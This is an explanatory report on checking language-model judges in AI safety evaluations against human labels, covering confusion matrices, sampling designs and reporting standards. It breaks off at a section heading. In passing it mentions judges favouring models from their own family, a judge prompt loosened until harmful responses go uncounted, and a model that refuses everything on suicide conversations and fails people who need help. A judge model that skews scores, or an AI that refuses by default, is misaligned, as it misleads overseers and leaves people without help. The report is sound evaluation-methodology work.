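# Human agreement checks for safety evaluations scored by a language model: why protocols require them, how large the calibration sample must be, and when it has to be redone

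## How a language model scores a safety evaluation, and what calibrating it means

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model produces output that a policy forbids, such as working instructions for a weapon or medical advice that could injure the person who follows it. Testers send the model a large set of prompts, collect the responses and count the unsafe ones. Code can do the counting when the right answer has a fixed form, but free text has to be read. Few teams can pay people to read thousands of responses every time a model changes, so many use a second language model to read them. Researchers call this second model an autograder, a grader or an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). This report calls it a judge.

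Judge models make mistakes, and those mistakes directly affect the published result. Evaluation protocols therefore increasingly ask testers to have people label a small sample of the same responses and to report how well the judge's verdicts match the human labels.

### One evaluation, step by step

A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts, and the choice of prompts limits what the final score can mean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes a set of conversations modelled on challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even a perfect judge would therefore measure only how often the model responds unsafely to these prompts, not how often ordinary users will get an unsafe response.

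Next, the tested model responds. A response can be a single reply, a long conversation, or the record of everything an agent did during a task. Testers also have to decide whether to leave the surrounding safeguards on. OpenAI left its system-level safeguards off to see how the model behaves by itself. The corpus is all the responses that the judge scores in one evaluation.

Someone then has to write a rubric, the criteria for what counts as unsafe. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, which either people or a judge can apply. Safety rubrics often have just two levels. A rubric for medical advice might count a response as unsafe if it recommends a dose without asking about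 other medicines. Two careful readers could still disagree about how to score a response that repeats the dose printed on the packet.

The judge receives the prompt, the response and the rubric together and returns a verdict, often with a short rationale. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, places such judges between code and human graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Human graders are the gold standard, though they are slow and expensive. A judge can score free text at scale, but it is non-deterministic, so the same response can get a different verdict on a second run. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. This is sensible, but a count of safe and unsafe responses has no place for "Unknown", so testers need a rule for those cases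 before they see the results.

An evaluation can use a judge for only some of its scores. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and agents work together, uses logs and task records to compute whether an agent took a protected action safely. It uses the judge only for outcomes in natural language and for the quality of the interaction.

The last step is to report a headline number, which goes by several names. OpenAI publishes a safe completion rate, where higher is better. For the earlier GPT-5, it said explicitly that language models did the grading. Testers who deliberately attack a model publish an attack success rate, where lower is better. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, converts the number of violating responses into a grade on its AILuminate benchmark. A chat model with more than three times as many violating responses as a reference system is graded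 "Poor".

All these numbers depend on the judge as well as on the tested model. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of automated attack tools, points out that an attack success rate is not an inherent property of a model, because the evaluator's verdicts define what counts as a success. Changing the judge can therefore change the rate even when the model stays the same. OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare results across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

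### The four cells

To find out how a judge errs, testers have both people and the judge score a set of responses, called the calibration sample, and compare the verdicts. The people should apply the same rubric as the judge. In *HAS-Bench*'s procedure, two reviewers label each item independently and a third settles their disagreements, which produces the human label. Everything that follows assumes that the human label is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they suppose that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed procedure has resolved it.

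When the judge and the human each choose between two verdicts, a table counting the four possible combinations is called a confusion matrix. The one below comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the sample had 855 items from a medical, a university and an Enron dataset. The counts are for responses the agents gave without memory.

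| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: unsafe | 79 | 4 | 83 |
| Human label: safe | 35 | 737 | 772 |
| Total | 114 | 741 | 855 |

The judge missed 4 unsafe responses and raised 35 false alarms. Three quantities follow from the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of responses labelled unsafe by people that the judge also flags: 79 of 83, or 95.2%.
- **Specificity** is the share of responses labelled safe by people that the judge also passes: 737 of 772, or 95.5%.
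- **Prevalence** is the true share of unsafe responses, as people would label them: 83 of 855, or 9.7%.

The judge does well on both error measures, but it flagged 114 responses, or 13.3% of the sample, which overstates the prevalence of unsafe responses by more than a third. When unsafe responses are rare, imperfect specificity causes most of the error. Here safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one, so a small error rate on safe responses produces many more mistakes than a similar rate on unsafe ones.

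The study's second table covers the same 855 items with the agents' memory switched on. Sensitivity rose to 98.9% (175 of 177), but specificity fell to 83.5% (566 of 678). Both rates depend on the rubric and the kind of response as well as the judge, and here the kind of response changed. The change in rates affected the study's main quantity, the number of cases in which memory made a response unsafe. The judge found 161 such cases and the human annotator found 81.

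A judge's errors can also hide a difference between two systems. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of a reference system's responses are unsafe, compared with 3% of a new model's. The judge would flag about 5.9% of the reference system's responses and 7.6% of the new model's. On a scale that grades by ratios, as AILuminate's does, the threefold difference would look like a factor of 1.3.

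For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, people checked Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts on 300 items and agreed with 269 of them, or 89.7%. That percentage doesn't show how the 31 disagreements split between false alarms and misses. The benchmark makes the tested models look less safe than they are if most were false alarms, and safer than they are if most were misses. An agreement figure is any statistic that measures how well the judge's verdicts match the human labels. Percentage agreement is one, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, is another.

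Sensitivity and specificity can swap meanings between this literature and the formulas behind it. Lee and colleagues score answers as correct or incorrect and treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. If "correct" is read as "safe", their sensitivity is what this report calls specificity, and their specificity is what it calls sensitivity.

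### Three things called calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for at least three activities, and the same phrase, "we calibrated the judge", can refer to any of them.

Calibrating the judge can mean measuring how well it agrees with people, without changing it. In the calibration protocol of *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of medical consultation agents, two board-certified clinicians label 200 instances using the judge's own rubric. The judge scores the same instances, and the researchers compute the agreement.

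Calibrating can also mean adjusting the judge so that it agrees better with human raters. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of how the style of chat models drifts, researchers collected five human ratings, with written reasons, for each of 36 items. They stored these as reference examples, and for each new response the system retrieved some of them and added them to the judge's prompt. Here the "calibration set" is material for building the judge, and using it produces a different judge. The researchers then measured the new judge's agreement with human ratings on a held-out set.

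The items used to tune a judge need to be separate from those used to test it, because a judge whose prompt contains the human answers to 36 items will naturally do well on those items. The International Network likewise advises, for evaluations in general, settling the prompts and settings on one set of data and reporting results on another. Anthropic's guide combines tuning and testing, recommending that teams closely calibrate judges with human experts as part of a process of "careful iteration". That may be fine for product development, but a reader of a safety claim needs to know which items were used to tune the judge and which to test it.

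Finally, calibration can mean correcting the score. Lee and colleagues use a calibration dataset to estimate the judge's two error rates, then use them in a formula that converts the raw share of verdicts into an estimate of the true share. This produces a corrected score without changing the judge or its individual verdicts.

From here on, calibration means measuring and correcting, unless the text says otherwise; changing the prompt or the rubric goes by the name of adjusting. (Machine learning has yet another sense, whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It plays no part here.)

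### When a rule is a requirement

Much of the published guidance on judges is advice, whereas a conformance requirement is something an evaluation must do or report before anyone may say that it follows the protocol. The distinction comes from technical standards. ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, define a requirement in Part 2 of their Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) as a set of objectively verifiable criteria that allow no deviation if a party wants to claim conformance. Requirements usually use the word "shall". A recommendation uses "should" and suggests a particularly suitable course without ruling out others. In specifications that follow the guidelines of the standards consortium OASIS, "must" creates a requirement only when it is written in capitals.

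A tester who ignores a requirement in this sense loses only the right to claim conformance with the document, unless a law or contract obliges them to follow it. Ignoring advice does not have even that consequence. For example, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, presents its draft practices for voluntary adoption.

ISO/IEC also rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because nobody can verify them, so "the judge shall be sufficiently reliable" would not count as a requirement. A rule about judges that an outsider can verify takes one of three forms.

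Under a disclosure rule, the tester must publish an agreement figure, whatever its value. *DailySafe*'s 89.7% is an example of such a figure. ISO/IEC accept lists of performance data for complex products where full limits are impractical, but the document must then specify how to measure and state the values. A protocol that asks only for "human agreement" lets testers choose the most flattering statistic. ISO/IEC do not accept disclosure in place of limits for health and safety requirements. It is debatable whether that exception covers a check on a measuring instrument, but there is reason for caution because publishing a bad figure does not improve it.

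A protocol can require the tester to **follow a procedure**, such as having people label a sample before the judge scores the corpus. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) sets out a protocol that requires testers to validate judges before using them. In a first trial, a small judge scored 54 items. For most kinds of label, its agreement with the author was at or near the level a judge would reach by always giving the most common answer. The author took this as support for the validation rule but not for using that judge. A procedure can therefore expose a bad judge, but the protocol needs a further rule to prevent testers from using it.

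A **pass mark** requires the agreement figure to clear a threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which concerns the accuracy of answers, not their safety, counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. ISO/IEC generally prefer performance rules, such as requiring a table to withstand a stability test, to design rules, such as requiring it to have four wooden legs. They also warn that performance rules can lead to long and costly testing, and for a judge, much of that cost is human labelling.

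A protocol can combine the three. A pass mark without a procedure is weak because a tester could meet it on an easy sample.

### A running example

The later calculations use an invented evaluation of 10,000 responses. The judge flags 1,200 of them as unsafe, so the raw score is 12%. A calibration sample has given a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which are treated as exact for now. This means the judge flags 90 of every 100 responses that people would label unsafe, and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 that people would label safe.

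| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would label unsafe | ? | ? | ? |
| People would label safe | ? | ? | ? |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Nobody has labelled the whole corpus, so the testers see only the bottom row of the table, but the prevalence they want is in the right-hand column. That prevalence cannot be 12%. If 1,200 responses were unsafe, this judge would flag 1,080 of them plus 440 of the 8,800 safe ones, and the headline rate would be 15.2%.

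## Why protocols require human agreement figures, and what they ask for

The testers in the running example know their judge's error rates because they paid people to label a calibration sample. Someone who reads a published safety evaluation usually learns only what share of the responses the judge flagged, such as 12%, and perhaps which model did the judging. The case for requiring testers to publish more rests partly on how judges make mistakes and partly on who chooses the judges.

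### An unchecked measuring instrument

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives three examples of major decisions that safety scores inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it ships with, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The company adds that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". When a language model scores the evaluation, its mistakes directly affect the result.

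One reason protocols single out the judge is that the variance it adds is unusually easy to measure. A few people with a rubric and a few hundred responses can find out how often a judge disagrees with them. The judge is only one source of variance, and probably not always the largest. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, warns that widening a test from a model to a system to several agents adds many more. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how difficult it is to make sure that results mean much outside the settings of the test, and nobody has a quick procedure for settling that.

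An outsider also can't tell from the judge's instructions how many unsafe responses it will miss. By contrast, if a company publishes sample prompts, anyone can read them and object that they are too easy.

The research organisation RAND also reports that existing judge methods suffer from bias, low robustness and poor alignment with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields. A particular judge may still be accurate, but choosing a strong model is a poor substitute for measuring its agreement with humans.

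The human agreement check matters more when the reader wants to draw conclusions from small differences between models. If one model responds unsafely 60% of the time and another 2%, almost any judge will rank them correctly. But when the rates differ by only a few percentage points, the judge's errors can easily be larger than the difference.

### What a reader cannot work out from the score

Very different corpora can produce the same headline number. Each of the three invented judges below flags 1,200 of 10,000 responses, so each evaluation reports 12%.

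| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsafe responses it flags | Safe responses it flags | Unsafe responses in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Jumpy | 90% | 90% | 225 | 975 | 250 |
| Lenient | 60% | 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 2,000 |

The true prevalence ranges from 2.5% to 20%, a factor of eight, and nothing in the score separates these cases.

A confidence interval does not measure the judge's errors. The International Network (AAIMES Network) proposes in a blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that almost all evaluations should report one. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. For 1,200 flags in 10,000 responses, the usual interval runs from about 11.4% to 12.6%. This interval accounts for chance in which prompts were included in the test,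 but treats the judge's verdicts as correct. Adding more responses narrows the interval without improving the judge, so a very large evaluation with a bad judge can look very precise.

The AAIMES Network treats judge errors as a separate problem. A judge that counts refusals may systematically misclassify responses, which biases the result. Human spot checks can catch this.

A very low score limits the number of false alarms. If a judge flags 50 of 10,000 responses, it has raised at most 50 false alarms, even if its specificity is poor on other material. But it could have missed any number of unsafe responses among the 9,950 it passed. Readers therefore most need to know the judge's sensitivity when the score is most reassuring, but a random calibration sample from such a corpus may contain hardly any unsafe responses on which to measure it.

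### Comparing results from different judges

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models in a comparison. One team can do that within one project, but the advice doesn't help a reader compare two companies that each built their own judge, or compare this year's result with last year's when the judge model is no longer available.

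Human labels provide a common reference point. If both companies know how their judges err relative to people who apply the same rubric, each can estimate the prevalence in its own corpus, and the two estimates can be compared. This is a good argument for calibration, but it justifies asking for much more than a human agreement figure. Both companies need the same rubric, similar raters, and the sensitivity and specificity of their judges. A kappa of 0.8 from each isn't enough, because kappa, like percentage agreement, does not separate misses from false alarms.

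Giving everyone the same judge would not solve the problem either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. If a company's judge does this when comparing the company's model with a competitor's, an agreement figure that pools both models' responses could be acceptable even though the judge scores one model too favourably. Testers who want to support a comparison should calibrate the judge separately on each model's responses.

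A scoring choice can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version that asks the model to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The answer format hid the difference in this case, but a judge that accepts nearly every answer would have the same effect.

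### The party that picks the judge

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Those companies choose their own judges. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But NPR reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

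This can bias a score even when nobody cheats. A team improving its judge's prompt might look through the flagged responses, find some that are plainly harmless, and loosen the prompt until those flags go away. The team has little reason to read the thousands of responses that the judge passed, so it never sees the harmful responses that the looser prompt now misses. The score falls with each round, even though every change is a reasonable correction.

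The direction of the bias depends on what the interested party wants to show. A developer benefits from a lenient judge when testing for harmful responses, but from a strict one when testing for dangerous capabilities, because each correct answer the judge rejects makes the model look less capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that overly rigid criteria, such as rejecting answers given in alternative units, can lower scores even when the capability is strong. Researchers who publish a new attack would like a high success rate, so they benefit from a judge that counts more attacks as successful.

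A human agreement figure limits this freedom less than it might seem, because the same party usually picks the sample, the raters and the statistic. If people rate 3% of responses unsafe, a judge that flags nothing agrees with them on the other 97%. The figure offers some protection if it shows separately how many unsafe responses the judge missed, and rather more if someone without a stake in the result draws the sample. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which at least lets readers know when to examine the figure more closely.

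### The exact demands

The current documents all say that testers should compare a model judge's scores with human scores, but they differ a good deal in what they require and in what happens if a tester doesn't comply.

The International Network's July 2026 guide twice tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample", and describes this as one of the most important procedural differences from human grading. It also tells them to check the judge for bias and keep logs of its assessments, which would let someone audit the verdicts later. Evaluators "may also consider" several judges or rubrics, inter-rater agreement, and prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine verdicts.

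The guide does not specify a sample size, a preferred statistic or a pass mark. It uses "should", which in ISO and IEC terms signals a recommendation. A tester could read "validated" as either "compared with people" or "compared with people and found good enough", and only the second reading would rule out a bad judge.

The guide's scope is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cite it in a safety evaluation. The International Network covers mostly capability evaluations and explicitly leaves out safeguard testing, in which testers try to break a system's protections, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A count of unsafe responses to a set of prompts is a propensity evaluation, so the guide can't be cited as a rule that already governs safety scores. Testers can still reasonably borrow its advice, because the argument for checking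 a judge doesn't depend on what it is judging. The Network itself extends the rule to language models that scan transcripts for cheating or for signs that the tested model knows it is in a test.

The AAIMES Network's blog post is about disclosure and covers more than automated evaluations. It says evaluators should publish the judge's prompt and model version, and report how far people audited automated measures for accuracy. Evaluators who did no audit would meet the last recommendation by saying so.

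NIST released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. It appears not to have finalized the draft, and the International Network was still linking to the initial version in July. The voluntary draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Testers who claim to follow NIST AI 800-2 should say which version they used, since a final one could differ.

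The two documents are also closely related, so a point they agree on does not have two independent endorsements. The International Network names the NIST draft as the main existing guidance it builds on, and NIST (2026) wrote in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the work of NIST's own centre, including the draft.

**STREAM.** This is the document with the most precise wording. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point if a model report satisfies it, half a point if the report meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Three criteria concern judges. One asks which model did the grading and how the testers modified it, and another asks about the grading instructions and process. The third, 2(v-c), concerns validation:

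- For the minimum, testers must state whether they compared the judge with human experts, with another automated grader, or with nothing. If they used experts, they must give the number and their qualifications.
- For full credit, they must also give a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation, and say whether the comparison covered all the responses or a subset.
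- If they did no validation, a brief explanation earns full credit.

Oddly, the last provision gives a full point to a team that skips the human check and explains that experts were too expensive, but only half a point to a team that has two microbiologists check its judge and leaves out the agreement statistic. This makes some sense because STREAM grades the reporting and leaves readers to assess the quality of the evaluation, and the first team's readers do know that the judge wasn't checked. But full credit on 2(v-c) doesn't show that anyone compared the judge with people.

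The standard also gives testers an example answer to imitate. In it, three experts with microbiology PhDs independently grade a random 10% of responses (192 of 1,920). Their grades have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. The experts also review the judge's outputs and report no egregious errors.

This is better than most one-sentence validations, but it omits information a careful reader would need. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 even if the judge scored every response two points higher than the experts did. The sample size would also be a problem in a safety evaluation with two verdicts. If 3% of responses were unsafe, a random sample of 192 would include about six unsafe ones, far too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

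Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating AI-based graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. These recommendations are not binding, but Anthropic also runs such tests on its own models, so readers can fairly judge its system cards by them.

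The table puts the two most specific documents, and the blog post, side by side.

| Document | What the tester has to do | Statistic | If the tester doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network guide | Validate the judge against people on a representative sample | Tester's choice | Departs from advice |
| AAIMES Network post | Disclose how far people audited automated scores | Tester's choice | Departs from advice |
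| STREAM, minimum | State what the testers compared the judge with, if anything | None needed | No credit |
| STREAM, full credit | Add a statistic and the coverage, or explain why there was no check | Kappa, alpha, Spearman or similar | Half credit |

None of these requirements sets a minimum level of agreement. Testers could earn full credit under STREAM with a judge whose kappa was 0.2, as long as they reported that figure. *Judge's Verdict* does set a minimum, but not for safety scores.

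The International Network points out that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that an evaluation's result reflects what the testers think it does, which would be hard to argue if nobody has checked the judge. But the requirement is general, so people can still disagree about how good the judge has to be.

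### What companies report

Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most of the evaluations, two analysts scored every criterion independently, and all three authors then met to resolve disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual evaluations did much worse than this combined total of 16. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for an open-ended test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Claude Opus 4's best result was 11 of 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5 of 19.

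These totals cover everything from threat models to human baselines, so they are evidence about reporting in general and only indirectly about judge validation. They are also dated, because the three reports came out before STREAM existed and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their finding that the reports were uneven is more useful here. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while the other two companies gave the baseline but no intervals. Each company evidently could have published what its competitors did, so secrecy and technical difficulty seem unlikely to explain most of the gaps. A one-line agreement statistic is among the easier things to add.

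### Borrowed agreement figures

Testers may be tempted to cite an agreement figure from an earlier study of the same judge instead of running their own check, especially when the judge comes with a public benchmark whose designers have already compared its scores with people's.

People can easily underestimate how much a borrowed agreement figure has to cover. The training method in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final response, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the response and the whole answer separately. The researchers pair answers whose overall scores differ by more than a threshold, and training gives more weight to whichever part, reasoning or response, differs more in harmfulness.

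Suppose a team with this setup cited a study in which people and the judge had agreed on 90% of whole answers. That would be some evidence about the overall scores but none about the reasoning scores, because nobody in the earlier study labelled reasoning on its own. The method exists for cases that combine correct reasoning with an unsafe answer or incorrect reasoning with a safe one. Hu and colleagues found that these made up about 15% of failures. A judge that does well on whole answers could still do badly on these cases.

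Even when the unit of text is the same, a judge's error rates can change if the response style differs, the rubric has changed, or the provider has updated the judge. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, switching on the agents' memory changed the judge's error rates.

The documents differ on whether testers can rely on agreement figures from earlier studies. The International Network's phrase "representative sample" seems to exclude them, since a sample of responses from another study does not represent the corpus being scored. STREAM counts only information that appears in the model report itself, so a citation alone earns no credit. But testers would get full credit under STREAM's explanation clause if they wrote that they did no validation because an earlier study had found good agreement.

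A published agreement figure is still a good reason to choose one benchmark over another. The International Network advises evaluators to document how accurately a benchmark measures what it claims to, using available information about its construction, validation and use by others. But evaluators shouldn't report the published figure next to the final score as if it described the judge's performance in their own evaluation.

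### Objections to the requirement

Any required number can become a formality. A team can label some easy responses, report 95% agreement in a footnote, and change nothing else. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping items whose value to outside reviewers was unclear and replacing vague questions with concrete ones. This seems to work only up to a point, since criterion 2(v-c) still lets the tester pick the statistic. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. For judges with two verdicts, though, requiring testers to publish the four counts of the confusion matrix and say how they chose the sample is both strict and hard to game. Any team that has done the check already has these numbers, and readers can use them to compute whichever statistic they trust.

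Those counts would not help if the rubric measures the wrong thing. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refuses everything does well on a refusal-based test but fails the person who needs help. People and a judge could agree perfectly on which responses were refusals, and their agreement would not reveal this problem. The remedy is a better rubric, but the problem is no reason to stop checking whether the judge applies the rubric correctly.

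Small evaluators have a more practical complaint, which is that the relative burden of labelling is heaviest for the smallest tests. The number of labels needed for a given precision depends only weakly on corpus size, and 200 labels are 2% of a corpus of 10,000 but 40% of a corpus of 500. At eight minutes per response, three experts who each grade 192 responses need about 77 hours in total. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators will often be short of resources and leaves open what they should prioritise. McCaslin and colleagues say that a reporting standard should not demand significantly more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves.

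It makes more sense to let small evaluators label fewer responses and report the resulting uncertainty than to exempt them. They are often the independent ones, and an exemption would make their results the easiest for a developer to dismiss. The AAIMES Network's principle that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact supports this approach. With a corpus of 500, having people read all of it may also be simpler than using a judge.

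A deeper objection is that human raters may be wrong about expert material, such as whether a laboratory protocol would work, and on some questions the judge may be more accurate than they are. Experts also disagree with each other. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which information security experts' ratings were especially inconsistent when the group was small. If three virologists split two to one and the judge agrees with the minority, the judge isn't clearly wrong.

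The right reference depends on what the raters are deciding. If they are deciding whether a response breaks a company's policy, human judgement is the right reference, even if it is messy, because the answer is largely a matter of how people interpret the policy. If they are deciding whether a lab protocol would work, testers should prefer an established answer key or an experimental result where they have one, because the answer is a fact about the world. In both cases, the judge's agreement with experts means little until readers know how well the experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.7 between judge and expert is excellent if two experts reach 0.72 with each other, but disappointing if they reach 0.95. STREAM asks for agreement between human graders only when people grade the evaluation itself. It should ask for it here too, because testers can currently report a judge's agreement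 with three experts without saying whether the three agreed.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that disclosure without a pass mark excludes nothing. McCaslin and colleagues openly accept that a model report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided it gives outside reviewers the information to see the flaws. That works for a specialist who reads the whole document, but headlines and slides will include the 12% without the kappa, and the people who make decisions from them will not correct the score themselves.

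But a bad pass mark could be worse than none, because it would favour whichever statistic the protocol happened to use. Publishing the agreement figure at least lets a regulator or customer apply a threshold suited to their own decision. Protocols can also exclude the worst cases without setting a threshold, by making the comparison with humans compulsory. If STREAM stopped accepting an explanation in place of a check, a model report could no longer get full credit for an untested judge.

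## Drawing the sample and collecting the human labels

A protocol can require a comparison with human labels and still leave testers to decide which responses people label, who labels them, and what the raters see while labeling. Each of these decisions can change the result a great deal. In one calculation below, the same judge appears to have a specificity of 95% or 58%, depending only on how the testers drew the sample.

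### Choosing what counts as one item

Each item in the calibration sample should be the same unit that the headline score counts. This is easy to get wrong with agents. The action safety rate in *HAS-Bench* counts a whole run as unsafe if the agent takes even one unsafe action, but the benchmark's audit plan has people label single actions. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of flagging at least one action in a run of twenty safe ones. Its specificity is then 99% on actions but 82% on runs of this length. Testers who label only actions need to convert the judge's error rate to whole runs, or label some whole runs as well.

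### Random, balanced and enriched samples

In a simple random sample, every response in the corpus has the same chance of selection. Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and any agreement figure computed on the sample therefore estimate the corpus values without adjustment.

*DailySafe* used this design, drawing 300 conversations from an evaluation of 16 models. It worked reasonably well because failures were common. The judge failed the models on about 43% of cases on average, so the sample should contain roughly 128 failures. But the sample has only about 19 conversations per model. The judge failed GPT-6 Sol on 7.5% of cases, so the sample probably includes one or two of that model's failures. The benchmark's 89.7% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge catches mistakes by the safest models, which are the most likely to reach the public.

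A random sample gives a poor estimate of a judge's sensitivity when unsafe responses are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 200 responses contains four unsafe ones on average, and about one time in eleven it contains one or none. With four unsafe responses, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A judge that misses three in ten unsafe responses would catch all four about a quarter of the time, for a measured sensitivity of 100%. The same sample measures specificity quite well, because it has about 196 safe responses.

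The obvious fix is to draw half the sample from the responses the judge flagged and half from those it passed. The table shows an invented corpus with 2% prevalence and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would label unsafe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| People would label safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

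If the testers draw 100 flagged and 100 passed responses, people will label about 27 of the flagged ones unsafe and 73 safe, and will usually label all of the passed ones safe. Computing the rates directly from these 200 items gives a sensitivity of about 99%, a specificity of about 58% and a percentage agreement of 63%, whereas agreement in the corpus is 95%. The rates are distorted because the sample includes 15% of the flagged responses but only 1% of the passed ones, so false alarms are heavily over-represented and misses hardly appear.

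Reweighting corrects this. Each sampled item counts for as many corpus items as it represents, here 6.7 for a flagged response and 93.3 for a passed one. Let F and P be the numbers of flagged and passed responses in the corpus, and let f and p be the shares of the sampled flagged and passed responses that people label unsafe. Then:

- sensitivity = F·f / (F·f + P·p)
- specificity = P·(1 − p) / (P·(1 − p) + F·(1 − f))

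On average the sample gives F·f = 180 and P·p = 20, which recovers the sensitivity of 90%. But the 100 passed responses contain only about 0.2 unsafe ones on average, so the estimate from any single sample can be far off. About four times in five, they include no unsafe responses and the estimate is 100%. If they include one, it represents 93 responses and the estimate falls to 66%. A sample balanced by verdict is therefore useful for estimating how many of the judge's flags are justified, but not how many unsafe responses it misses.

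To measure misses, testers need to oversample responses that are likely to be unsafe even though the judge passed them. They could find these by using a second judge, by running the first judge with an over-cautious prompt, or by looking at types of prompt that have caused trouble before. Suppose a second judge marks 400 of the 9,330 passed responses as suspicious, and these include 16 of the 20 misses. A random draw of 100 suspicious responses will contain about four misses, each with a weight of four, which makes the estimate of sensitivity much steadier.

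The testers still have to draw from the other 8,930 passed responses. If they don't, the estimate will omit the four misses among those responses, because no weight can make a sample represent responses that had no chance of selection. Unsafe responses that someone writes specially for the sample or takes from another evaluation can't be weighted to represent the corpus either, though they can show whether the judge catches that kind of material.

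Sampling can also be unequal for reasons unrelated to the judge. In *Qistas* (2026), a fairness evaluation protocol, two people rate every response to one type of item, 25% of responses to another and 15% to a third. The fully rated type makes up 13% of the items across the three types but 45% of the rated responses. An unweighted agreement figure pooled over all the ratings would therefore overrepresent that type.

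| Design | Correct without weights | Correct only with weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity, agreement figures | None | Few unsafe items when harm is rare |
| Balanced by verdict | Share of flags that are right, share of passes that are wrong | Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity, agreement figures | One missed response can swing the sensitivity |
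| Enriched with likely unsafe responses | Rates within each group drawn | Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity, agreement figures | Depends on how well the screening finds misses |

### Keeping the tuning items separate

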